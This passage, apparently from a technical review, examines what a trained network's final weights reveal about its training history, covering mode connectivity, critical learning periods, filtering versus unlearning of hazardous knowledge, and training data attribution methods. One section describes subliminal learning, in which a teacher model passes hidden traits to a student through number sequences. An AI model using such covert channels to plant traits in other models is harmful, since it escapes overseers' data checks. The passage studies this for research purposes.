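When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, neither jump clearly occurred. They conclude that the models need syntactic attention to develop grammatical abilities, though they acknowledge that the models eventually found other ways to represent some of what they had missed. The conclusion is too strong for grammar as a whole, because the models still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5. The penalty used to suppress this attention also discouraged heads from using grammatically linked words for any purpose, so part of the damage may come from missing information about those words.

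Brief suppression avoids this second problem, because the penalty ended long before the final test. Suppressing syntactic attention briefly made its jump come earlier and grow larger. If suppression lasted too long, the jump never came. The worst models were released from the penalty around step 6,000, when suppressed models were in the middle of a different sudden improvement. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with some other useful strategy early in training. Brief suppression also gave a small advantage in loss, but this was no longer significant in longer runs.

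Researchers can measure the amount of syntactic attention in finished models, but those measurements would have been a poor guide to its role in learning. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the amount of syntactic attention and the models' abilities across ordinary training runs with different seeds.

### Forking a run

Researchers can also leave the architecture and the loss alone and change only the noise. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for k steps and made two copies. They then finished training the copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the pictures. To compare the results, they blended the two sets of weights:

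w(α) = α · w₁ + (1 − α) · w₂

They measured the error for values of α from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero (in practice, below 2 percentage points), the networks are linearly mode connected.

The network a·b·x illustrates this. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both multiply the input by 6. Halfway between them, the weights (1.5, 4.5) multiply it by 6.75, so the barrier is low. The weights (−2, −3) also multiply the input by 6, but halfway between them and (2, 3) both weights are zero, and the network outputs zero for every input. A high barrier can therefore separate two networks that compute the same function.

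When Frankle and colleagues forked the runs before any training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. The barrier on test images was gone for forks made from 1.5% of the way through training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, both on CIFAR-10, and from 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50, both on ImageNet. Copies forked later have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length run for every copy after the fork, and got indistinguishable results.

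After that early point, noise no longer affected which linearly connected region a network ended in. This partly answers the origin question, since it shows when one kind of chance stopped mattering. Anyone can compute the barrier between two finished networks, but finding that point requires new training runs from an early checkpoint.

In one case from the same study, early weights were useful in themselves. Frankle and colleagues pruned a version of VGG-16 to 5.5% of its weights, keeping those that were largest at the end of training. They reset the remaining weights to their original starting values and trained them again. The small network reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the full network and only 90.2% for the small network with new random starting values. The finished weights were enough to choose which connections to keep, but not to determine their starting values.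 In larger networks, the method worked only when the researchers reset the weights to their values from early in training. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the sparsest of these subnetworks can reach full accuracy only if the full network is already robust to noise at that point in training.

### Text classifiers in separate basins

Fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times also amounts to forking a run. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes copies of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored similarly on the usual test, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on one category of HANS, a harder test that catches models that accept a sentence because it reuses the words of another. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" uses the main words of "The dog scared the cat" but does not follow from it.

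In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured barriers between models from this collection. The models that did best on the harder test were linearly connected to one another, and so were those that did worst, but large barriers separated the two groups. They then sorted all the models into clusters using only their loss on ordinary sentences. A model's cluster was a much better predictor of whether it would get the trick sentences wrong than the sharpness of the loss around its weights. The same approach worked for models that judged whether two questions were duplicates.

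The difference in generalisation was therefore present in the final weights, and researchers with several finished models to compare could detect it without trick sentences. They could not tell from those weights whether the weaker models were merely slower to learn, so Saphra and her co-authors turned to checkpoints. The clusters also differed somewhat in their loss on ordinary sentences, so the usual test was of some use.

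### Bracket classifiers that follow different rules

In real text, nobody knows all the rules that a classifier might have learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used an artificial task with two known solutions. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "(())))". A network could classify all of these correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two numbers. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers in the wrong order and so reveal which rule a network follows.

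The networks differed in depth, number of heads, weight decay and random seed. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but on the revealing strings some checked the nesting and others counted. One-layer networks never learned to check the nesting, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending partly on the seed. A few one-layer networks trained without weight decay judged the revealing strings by their first bracket alone, although they could not have been using that shortcut on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from earlier in training. Checkpoints give this some support, because one-layer networks that ended up counting had often seemed to use the shortcut at an earlier stage.

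The finished networks contained enough information to predict the rule. Some had attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered the opening brackets before them, and these networks usually turned out to check nesting. Li and colleagues could identify the heads from ordinary strings alone.

In ablation tests, disabling one type of tracking head made networks worse at applying the nesting rule to the revealing strings, but disabling another type made them better at it, even though both types were signs that a network had learned the rule. On ordinary strings, removing all the attention patterns at once reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Li and colleagues conjecture that the harmful heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A changed training run could test the first idea by adding a penalty that prevents these heads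 from forming. If networks still learned to check nesting, the heads would not be necessary for learning the rule.

### Blurred pictures early in training

A temporary change in the training data can have permanent effects. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures for some number of epochs and then on clear ones for 160 more. The network recovered if the blur ended early enough, but if it lasted longer than 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as usual. They also started a 40-epoch period of blur at different points in training. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, when the network would normally still be improving quickly, and little or none when it began late.

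Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels did almost no lasting harm once the researchers restored the correct data. Even replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred pictures that real ones contain no fine detail.

The researchers found the same pattern with a constant step size, so it does not depend on the shrinking step size in the main experiment, which makes late corrections harder. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a related effect in networks that receive pictures from two sensors. When one sensor's pictures were blurred for a short period early in training, the neurons encoded information only from the other sensor, even after 180 epochs of normal training.

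These results bear on both the origin question and the further-training question. The early blur affects later learning only through the current weights and optimiser state, so once these are known, the training history adds nothing to a prediction of later learning. The damaged network can be recognised at the end of training because it makes more errors and its Fisher information (the sensitivity of its predictions to the weights) remains higher. But a network can perform badly for many reasons, so identifying early blur as the cause here required the altered runs. Achille and colleagues say that no amount of further training repairs the damage, but 160 epochs cannot establish that.

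### Leaving knowledge out or removing it later

A developer who does not want a language model to know about a dangerous subject can filter the subject out of the pretraining data, or train on everything and then try to remove the knowledge (unlearning). Either method may produce a model that fails questions about the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering, based on experiments with models of 6.9 billion weights. Models that had behaved similarly responded differently to further training, and filtering gave more durable protection. This matters for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and continue training.

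Two models can both appear ignorant and yet differ in this way, as in the network a·b·x with weights (a, b). Suppose the dangerous knowledge is the ability to multiply by 6. A network that learned it and then had one weight set to zero might have the weights (0, 6), while one that never learned it might have (0, 0.1). Both output 0 for every input. After one training step towards the output 6 for the input 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, the first network has the weights (0.36, 6) and multiplies by 2.16. The second has the weights (0.006, 0.1) and multiplies by 0.0006. The first network relearns faster because its weight b = 6 survived the unlearning.

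If two models get identical further training from a fresh optimiser, any difference in the results must come from their weights. The comparison therefore shows a limit of testing behaviour, not of studying the final weights. Someone who has only the finished model can run the test by training a copy on the subject and measuring how fast it learns. A record of the training data is still useful because it can give a developer reason to expect slow relearning before anyone attempts it, though the strength of that reason depends on how much the filter missed.

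### Traits passed on through number sequences

Filtering by subject assumes that a text affects a model through what it is about. Experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), contradicted this assumption. They told a "teacher" language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and answered in cat puns. The effect, called subliminal learning, appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two smaller open-weight models.

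One possible explanation is that the teacher and the student start from the same weights. The network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how this could work. The input (1, 0) stands for a question about cats, and (1, 1) for a request for numbers. The teacher has moved from the original weights, (0, 0), to (1, 0), so it outputs 1 for both inputs. Each student in the table trains only to copy the teacher's output for (1, 1).

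| Student's starting weights | Weights after training | Change in output about cats |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), as the teacher's | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 to 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 to 0 |
| (−1, 3) | (−1.5, 2.5) | −1 to −1.5 |

The student that shares the teacher's starting point acquires half of the trait. Of the other two, one learns nothing and one moves away from the teacher.

The calculation extends to larger networks if the weight changes are small. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on the copied inputs with respect to the weights. With squared error as the loss, a student with the same starting weights takes the step η·JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is η·|JΔ|², which is never negative. So if the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient descent step on some loss, then to first order, copying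 the teacher cannot raise that loss for the student, whatever the inputs.

This applies only partly to the number experiments, in which a prompt gave the teacher its trait and its weights did not have to change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* offers a rival explanation, attributing the effect to LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, transfer depends on how the student was trained as well as on its starting weights. Researchers cannot easily check this for OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

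Similar traits also tend to transfer together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds clusters of related traits and follows them through training. The student at first recovers similar traits together, but the effects later become more distinct, as if the traits were competing.

The student model's preference for cats is in its final weights, and an investigator can find it by asking the model a few questions. It is much harder to work out from the finished model where the preference came from. Reading the training data would not help much either, because it contains only numbers. The investigator would need to know which model produced them.

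### Choosing data to produce a chosen structure

Wang and Murfet try to use the link between data and internal structure deliberately, in a method they call patterning. Let μ be a list of internal quantities, such as the LLCs of two competing solutions, and let h describe the mixture of training data. For small changes,

dμ = χ · dh

where χ is the table of these responses, the susceptibilities. To find the data that would produce a desired change, the researchers solve the equation in reverse:

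dh = χ⁺ · dμ

χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect, if any change does.

They first applied this to the induction circuit in the two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They used susceptibilities measured in a trained model to identify the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, many of which were in repeated phrases. They then trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual towards the loss, with four seeds for each setting. When the tokens didn't count at all, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they counted four times as much, the heads formed earlier and were stronger, and models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two.

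Wang and Murfet's harder test used the bracket task of Li and colleagues, in which a nesting rule and a counting rule both fit the training data perfectly. They looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other, so that a Bayesian learner would favor that rule less. Nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC mainly for the nesting rule. Strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets seemed likely to raise it for the counting rule. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the training data gives a network no direct evidence of which rule to follow.

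Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data. The nesting rule requires a network to reject the revealing strings, so they scored each network by the share it rejected.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" strings learned to count. The "almost equal" strings moved the average in the intended direction. They were meant to do so by raising the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that holds only for small changes.

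These experiments give a causal answer to part of the origin question, because changing the data changed which rule the networks learned. Testing a finished network on the revealing strings shows which rule it learned, but not which training strings favoured that rule. Yet the researchers did not need the training trajectories to choose their data. They decided how to alter the next run using the data and susceptibilities measured around the weights of networks that had already finished training. It is less clear how much the theory contributed, because someone might have guessed without it that strings with two brackets too many would encourage a network to count. A comparison with strings chosen by such guesses would show whether the susceptibilities did better.

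## How much of its training a finished network retains

Altering the data and retraining shows directly what an example contributed, but nobody can retrain a large model once for each of millions of examples. Training data attribution methods try to estimate the result without retraining. Some use only the finished weights, and others follow the training trajectory. Both kinds can predict the effect of removing certain examples, so researchers can compare them by removing those examples and retraining.

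### An estimate from the final weights

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and trains on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(w − z)² on each number z. The average loss is lowest at the mean, w = 3. Without the 6, it would be lowest at 1.5.

The influence function estimates such a change without retraining the network. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) give one example z an importance of 1 + ε. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting ε = −1 removes the example. The formula then follows in three steps.

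1. At the best weights for a given ε, the total slope is zero:
   ∇J(w) + (ε/N)·∇L(z, w) = 0
   Here J is the average loss over all N examples and L is the loss on z.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives
   H·dw/dε + (1/N)·∇L(z, w) = 0
   where H is the curvature (second derivative) of J.
3. Solving for dw/dε, and following that straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1, gives
   change in w ≈ (1/N)·H⁻¹·∇L(z, w)

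For the 6, the slope is 3 − 6 = −3, the curvature is 1 and N is 3. The predicted change is −1, so the formula gives a new weight of 2, but the true value is 1.5. The error arises because the formula uses the curvature of all three examples, including the one removed. This error matters less in larger datasets. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change would be only 0.1% too small.

To predict how a change in the weights affects an output, researchers multiply that change by the slope of the output with respect to the weights. In a large network, the curvature matrix H has far too many entries to compute, so researchers often use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from smaller matrices.

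### What the order of the data changes

The formula assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which Bae and colleagues consider unrealistic for neural networks. It also does not account for when the network saw an example.

Suppose the same model starts at w = 0 and trains on each number once, moving the weight halfway towards it: w ← w + ½(z − w). In the order 1, 2, 6, the weight becomes 0.5, then 1.25, then 3.625. In the order 6, 2, 1, it becomes 3, then 2.5, then 1.75. Without the 6, the final weight would be 1.25 in the first order and 1 in the second.

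| Order | True change without the 6 | Influence function | TracIn | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | −2.375 | −0.79 | −2.375 | −2.375 |
| 6, 2, 1 | −0.75 | −1.42 | −3 | −0.75 |

The 6 mattered less in the run where it came first, because later updates erased most of its effect. The influence function, applied at each final weight, predicts the opposite, because the final weight in that run is further from 6.

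TracIn adds up how much each update on an example changed the output of interest at the time, usually estimating this from a few checkpoints. In the table, the sign is reversed to show the effect of removing the example. TracIn is right when the 6 comes last, but when the 6 comes first it counts the full jump of 3, even though three quarters of that jump later disappeared. Bae and colleagues say that TracIn's connection to the effect of removing data is unclear, but that it has proved useful for finding mislabelled examples.

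Unrolling accounts for the later updates, each of which multiplies an earlier change in the weights by 1 − ηH, which here is ½. When the 6 comes first, its update of 3 is halved twice, to 0.75. Unrolling is exact in this model, but in a real network it is still a linear approximation, because removing an example also changes the slopes and curvatures at later steps.

### Approximate and exact unrolling

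Unrolling a whole training run normally requires every intermediate state of the network. Bae and colleagues avoid this with SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average slope and curvature as constant within each. Over a segment of K steps, the share of an earlier change that survives in a direction with curvature σ is about

e^(−ηKσ)

With a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, a direction with curvature 1 keeps about 0.005% of the change, while one with curvature 0.001 keeps 99%. The exactly solvable linear models likewise kept traces of their starting weights only in directions that training did not change. SOURCE doesn't require the exact time at which the network trained on an example, since it estimates the average effect of training on it at some point in the segment.

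Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments in most of their experiments with SOURCE. Its advantage over influence functions was clearest in networks trained for only three epochs and in networks trained on one dataset and then another. An influence function cannot separate the two datasets, and computing it on the combined data assumes that the final weights are optimal for both.

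*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly. The method gives every training example an importance of 1 and calculates how a small change in each importance would alter one output of the finished network. It starts from the slope of that output at the last step and works backwards through every update, saving some states of the network and recomputing the others. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such calculation gives predictions for every subset of the data, because the predicted effect of removing several examples is the sum of their separate effects.

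### The methods on a shared task

To score a method, researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain once for each subset, and compare the method's predicted changes in the loss on a test example with the actual changes. The usual score is the rank correlation between the two, which is about 0 for random predictions.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and tested four methods on it. They retrained the model 400 times and averaged the scores over 50 test examples. TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses gradients so it can search large datasets.

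| Method | What it uses from training | Score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every update | 0.98 | 3–5 times the cost of training, for each output |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 | EK-FAC's cost multiplied by the number of checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | 0.26 | Curvature and gradients, reusable for many outputs |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint | 0.18 | Compressed gradients, reusable for many outputs |

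The gap between MAGIC and EK-FAC does not measure how much information the final weights lack, because EK-FAC also approximates the curvature, and a better method using the same weights might score higher. The comparison also probably favours MAGIC, because Quirke and colleagues copied the fine-tuning set-up that Ilyas and Engstrom used for it. MAGIC predicts the effect of data in one particular run, whereas SOURCE estimates an average over many possible runs.

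Ilyas and Engstrom report a similar gap between MAGIC and existing methods in other tests. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell when the researchers removed as much as 20% of the data, because the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

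The computation MAGIC needs grows with the number of predictions it explains. Explaining one prediction of the CIFAR-10 classifier took about 15 minutes on a single GPU, and the rival methods were 20 to 100 times slower. But explaining 1,000 predictions would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the computation for EK-FAC would hardly change. Methods that use one checkpoint also extend to much larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC and two simpler methods on models with up to 110 billion weights using four GPUs, although their speed test covered only 512 training sequences.

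Access is often the bigger obstacle. Quirke and colleagues note that developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final checkpoint, so outsiders can apply MAGIC or SOURCE only to fine-tuning they do themselves. The methods can still be useful within that limit. Quirke and colleagues took one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which had trained on little text about dangerous biology, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most of them from a collection other researchers had built for experiments on unlearning hazardous knowledge. They then used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the model's score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without those tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

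### When following the trajectory fails

Even with the whole trajectory, estimates of a training example's effect can be poor. Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and tested it by removing one example from one update and replaying the rest of the run. For GPT-2 at the lowest of three learning rates, the correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84. For a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Larger steps make each straight-line approximation less accurate, and the errors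 build up over longer runs.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme form of the same problem when MAGIC is applied to a complete training run. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tested them on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order of operations missing from the training data. In a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step as the calculation moved backwards. At 0.45% per step, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁹ over 30,518 steps. The calculation overflowed, and 45% of the scores had no finite value.

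Capping the derivative made every score finite, but the scores were still inaccurate. Their correlation with retraining was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 retrained models per seed, neither differed reliably from chance. Results were much better over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million weights, MAGIC's median score was at least 0.86 in each of four 100-step windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. A simpler method that compares gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retraining tests.

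The near-perfect results come from fine-tuning, small classifiers and short windows. Researchers can define the derivative for a full pretraining run, but Lee and colleagues found that even a finite estimate of it did not predict the effect of removing data.

### The run that happened and the average run

A training example's contribution can mean the difference it makes on average, over models trained with different seeds, or the difference it made in the run that produced the model being studied. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two.

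In the small model, the numbers 1, 2 and 6 can come in six orders. Removing the 6 lowers the final weight by 0.75 to 2.5, depending on the order, and by 1.5 on average. Even the exact average could therefore be off by a factor of two for the run that took place.

Ilyas and Engstrom express this as a split in the prediction error. If f is the output of a model trained on a given dataset and f̂ is the prediction, then

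average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average f)² + variance of f

The variance between runs comes from the seed, and no method that considers only the choice of data can reduce it. Fixing the seed and the data order removes it. A perfect method for single runs could also give the average effect if it were repeated over many seeds, but the effect in one run cannot be worked out from the average.

Bae and colleagues prefer the average effect across runs because the effect in any one run may be noisy and idiosyncratic. Lee and colleagues found such noise when they scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Broader patterns did recur across runs, with worked arithmetic examples and simple sums over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

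Lee and colleagues also removed a whole category of data, the worked examples, and continued training the larger model from a point where it had just begun to solve the test problems. It ended up solving none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly for the format.

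If many seeds produce the same ability, the average effect of the data is the better explanation of where that ability came from, but if only some seeds produce it, an investigator has to look at the particular run.

### Why the last checkpoint cannot always settle the matter

The contribution of an example to a particular run is not always in the final weights, even for someone who also has the training data. Compare these two runs of the small model:

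| Starting weight | Order | Final weight | Final weight without the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 6 | 3.625 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 6 | 3.625 | 3.75 |

Both runs use the same three numbers and end at the same weight, but the 1 raised the final weight in one run and lowered it in the other. No method that receives only the final weight and the data can identify the 1's effect correctly in both runs, however good its approximations, because that effect depends on training history that the finished network doesn't retain.

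Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) accept this limit in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They argue that when only the final model is available, one should measure how sensitive it is to an example now, rather than how much the example contributed in the past. To do this, they continue training the model with and without the example and compare the outputs. They average over many random data orders and correct for changes that further training would cause anyway.

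By this standard, one of the simplest methods was among the best at first. It multiplies the gradient of the training example's loss by the gradient of the test output, both taken at the final weights. Its agreement with real further training was often high after a few steps but declined as training went on. Most influence-function methods were steadier but peaked lower. Agreement was much lower for an image classifier and a text classifier than for small networks trained on tables of data. Wei and colleagues conclude that the field needs better approximations.

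The final weights can be used to work out how further training would change a network, once the future data and optimiser are specified. That may be all a developer needs to decide whether to keep an example in the next round of training, but an investigator who wants to know where a behaviour came from also needs information about the earlier training.

### Influence that changes during training

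An example's influence may also change during training. Early on, a sentence about canaries may improve a network's predictions about robins, because the network is still learning what birds have in common. Later, when it has to tell the two apart, the same sentence may make those predictions worse.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) uses singular learning theory to predict how a training example's influence changes during training, including reversals of sign and sharp peaks when a network moves between stages. The paper confirms these predictions in a toy model that learned a hierarchy of concepts, and finds that the influence of tokens in language models also changes in line with known stages of development. An influence score from the last checkpoint gives only the final value, which could have the opposite sign to the example's influence earlier in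 training.

Ordinary influence functions are a poor fit for this theory because they require the inverse of H, which does not exist if the loss is flat in some direction. A Bayesian version avoids the inverse. If βᵢ is the importance of example i, ℓᵢ its loss and f the output of interest, then under the posterior

d(average f)/dβᵢ = −Cov(f, ℓᵢ)

An example therefore has a large influence if its loss and the output tend to vary together as the weights change. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a flat prior, this formula again predicts that removing the 6 would leave a weight of 2. In a large network, researchers would have to sample weights near the checkpoint, so they would face the same difficulties as in estimating the LLC.

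### Reading the history back

Although final weights do not determine the whole history, they may retain a good deal of it. In the small model, all six orders of 1, 2 and 6 lead to different final weights when training starts from 0:

| Order | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3.625 |
| 2, 1, 6 | 3.5 |
| 1, 6, 2 | 2.625 |
| 2, 6, 1 | 2.25 |
| 6, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 1.75 |

Someone who knew the numbers, the learning rule and the starting weight could work out the order of the numbers from the final weight. They would need the starting weight because the order 2, 1, 6 also leads to 3.625 when the weight starts at 1.

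Language models also retain traces of the order of their training data. Biderman and colleagues note that data from later in training generally has more influence on a model's behaviour. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the order in a model's outputs, so in some cases an investigator doesn't need the weights to detect it. The investigator still needs to know which texts the model was trained on, because the outputs alone don't provide a list of those texts.

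Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's activations encode how recently it learned something, so part of its training history is available to anyone who can run the finished model and inspect its activations. To date what the model learned, a researcher would need some facts whose place in training is already known. The researcher would also have to separate recency from how common or difficult a fact is, since these can be correlated in ordinary training data.

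Some traces of training appear only when a network learns something new. Lee and colleagues trained one model on computer code and another on web text, both without arithmetic exercises. Neither model solved any of the 200 test problems. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, the code model solved 130 and the web-text model solved 26. As with filtering and unlearning, the earlier test had not revealed this difference.

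Comparing a model with its earlier version makes it easier to find out what the model learned in its most recent training. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that the differences between the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version reveal what the fine-tuning was about. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning leaves readable traces, but the method requires checkpoints from both before and after the fine-tuning.

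The small model shows why the earlier checkpoint helps. Its weight moves halfway towards each number, so if the weight was 1.25 before its last update and 3.625 after it, the update must have been on the number 6. The final weight alone would also fit an update on 4 from 3.25. Outsiders can compare the weights before and after tuning for many open-weight models, whose developers publish both the base and the tuned version, but not for a model released only in its tuned form.

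## Predicting the outcome from early training

While a network is training, its final weights do not exist. A developer who wants to know how the network will turn out has only the checkpoints saved so far, the data, the training settings and the results of earlier runs. The argument that weights are enough doesn't help, because it assumes the finished weights are available.

The current weights, the optimiser state and the remaining data determine the rest of the run, so the developer could learn the outcome by finishing it. A forecast is useful only if it takes less time or compute than that. In principle, it needs nothing from before the current checkpoint. But nobody can work out the rest of a long run from one set of weights without running it, and earlier checkpoints may help by showing how fast the network is changing.

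### What a forecast has to beat

The simplest way to forecast a behaviour is to extend its past trend. If a model's accuracy on some task is 10% at step 1,000, 20% at step 2,000 and 30% at step 3,000, a straight line predicts 40% at step 4,000. A measurement of the model's internals that also predicts 40% adds nothing to this forecast. For rare outcomes, the simplest forecast is that they won't happen. If one feature in a hundred survives training, predicting that none will survive is right 99% of the time.

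It also matters when the researchers learned the outcome. In a retrospective fit, they know how a run ended and search its saved checkpoints for a quantity that changed beforehand. If they check enough quantities, they will probably find one that did. In a held-out test, they fit a rule on some runs and apply it to others. In a prospective forecast, they state the prediction before the outcome exists, so they can't adjust it to match.

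### Loss

Developers routinely make prospective forecasts of loss. They train several small models, fit a scaling law to the results and extrapolate to a larger one. A common form is

L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−b)

where C is the computing budget and L∞ is a floor that no budget can get below. Suppose each of three models uses ten times the compute of the one before, and their losses are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.64 nats above the floor. The next model in the series should finish about 0.51 nats above it. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues say that laboratories use such forecasts to plan runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. They add that researchers have recently extended the method to some benchmarks.

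Researchers who can forecast a network's loss can't always forecast its abilities. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that sudden new abilities are often an effect of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Here a researcher could forecast the chance for each token, which changes smoothly, and use it to calculate the chance of a correct answer. But Barez and colleagues also cite sudden changes in the losses on individual examples, which this argument can't explain.

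Scaling laws also leave out the starting weights. Sharafi and colleagues, for example, trained a small regression network whose final loss depended on its random starting weights. They tried to predict that loss from finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast two nearly identical sets of weights move apart or together during training. Differences between the two sets shrink quickly in steep valleys and grow where the loss curves downwards.

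Sharafi and colleagues report that monitoring these exponents during training lets researchers predict the final loss, although the relation between the two changed with the initial weights and the type of neuron. The exponents depend on the curvature of the loss. In a large network, researchers would have to approximate that curvature, as they do in training data attribution.

### Memorised text

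A developer may want to know whether a language model will memorise a particular passage, such as someone's medical details. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested two low-compute ways to predict this before a 12-billion-weight Pythia model finished training. One was to check whether a smaller, fully trained model had memorised the passage, and the other was to check an early checkpoint of the large model. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

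Precision is the share of the predicted passages that the large model did memorise. Recall is the share of the passages memorised by the large model that the test predicted. Recall matters more to a developer worried about leaks, because a false alarm wastes only a trial that takes little compute, while a missed passage ends up in a model that took far more compute to train.

The table arranges some of the results by compute. Its compute figures rely on the researchers' assumption that compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens.

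| Predictor | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 1.4 billion weights | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 12-billion model, stopped early | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Finished model, 2.8 billion weights | 23% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 12-billion model, stopped early | 30% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion weights | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 12-billion model, stopped early | 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |

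Both methods were reliable when they predicted that the model would memorise a passage, but not when they predicted that it wouldn't. Even after using more than half of the full training compute, the better method missed a fifth of the passages the model memorised.

With similar compute, the smaller finished models had higher recall than the early checkpoints. An earlier draft of the paper had reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The 2026 position paper still says that intermediate checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models, and takes this as a sign that the training trajectory holds information that finished models lack. The corrected figures don't support that comparison. Larger models stopped early were better only when compute was limited to less than about 1% of the full run. From about 10% upwards, the smallest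 model that could use the available compute was best.

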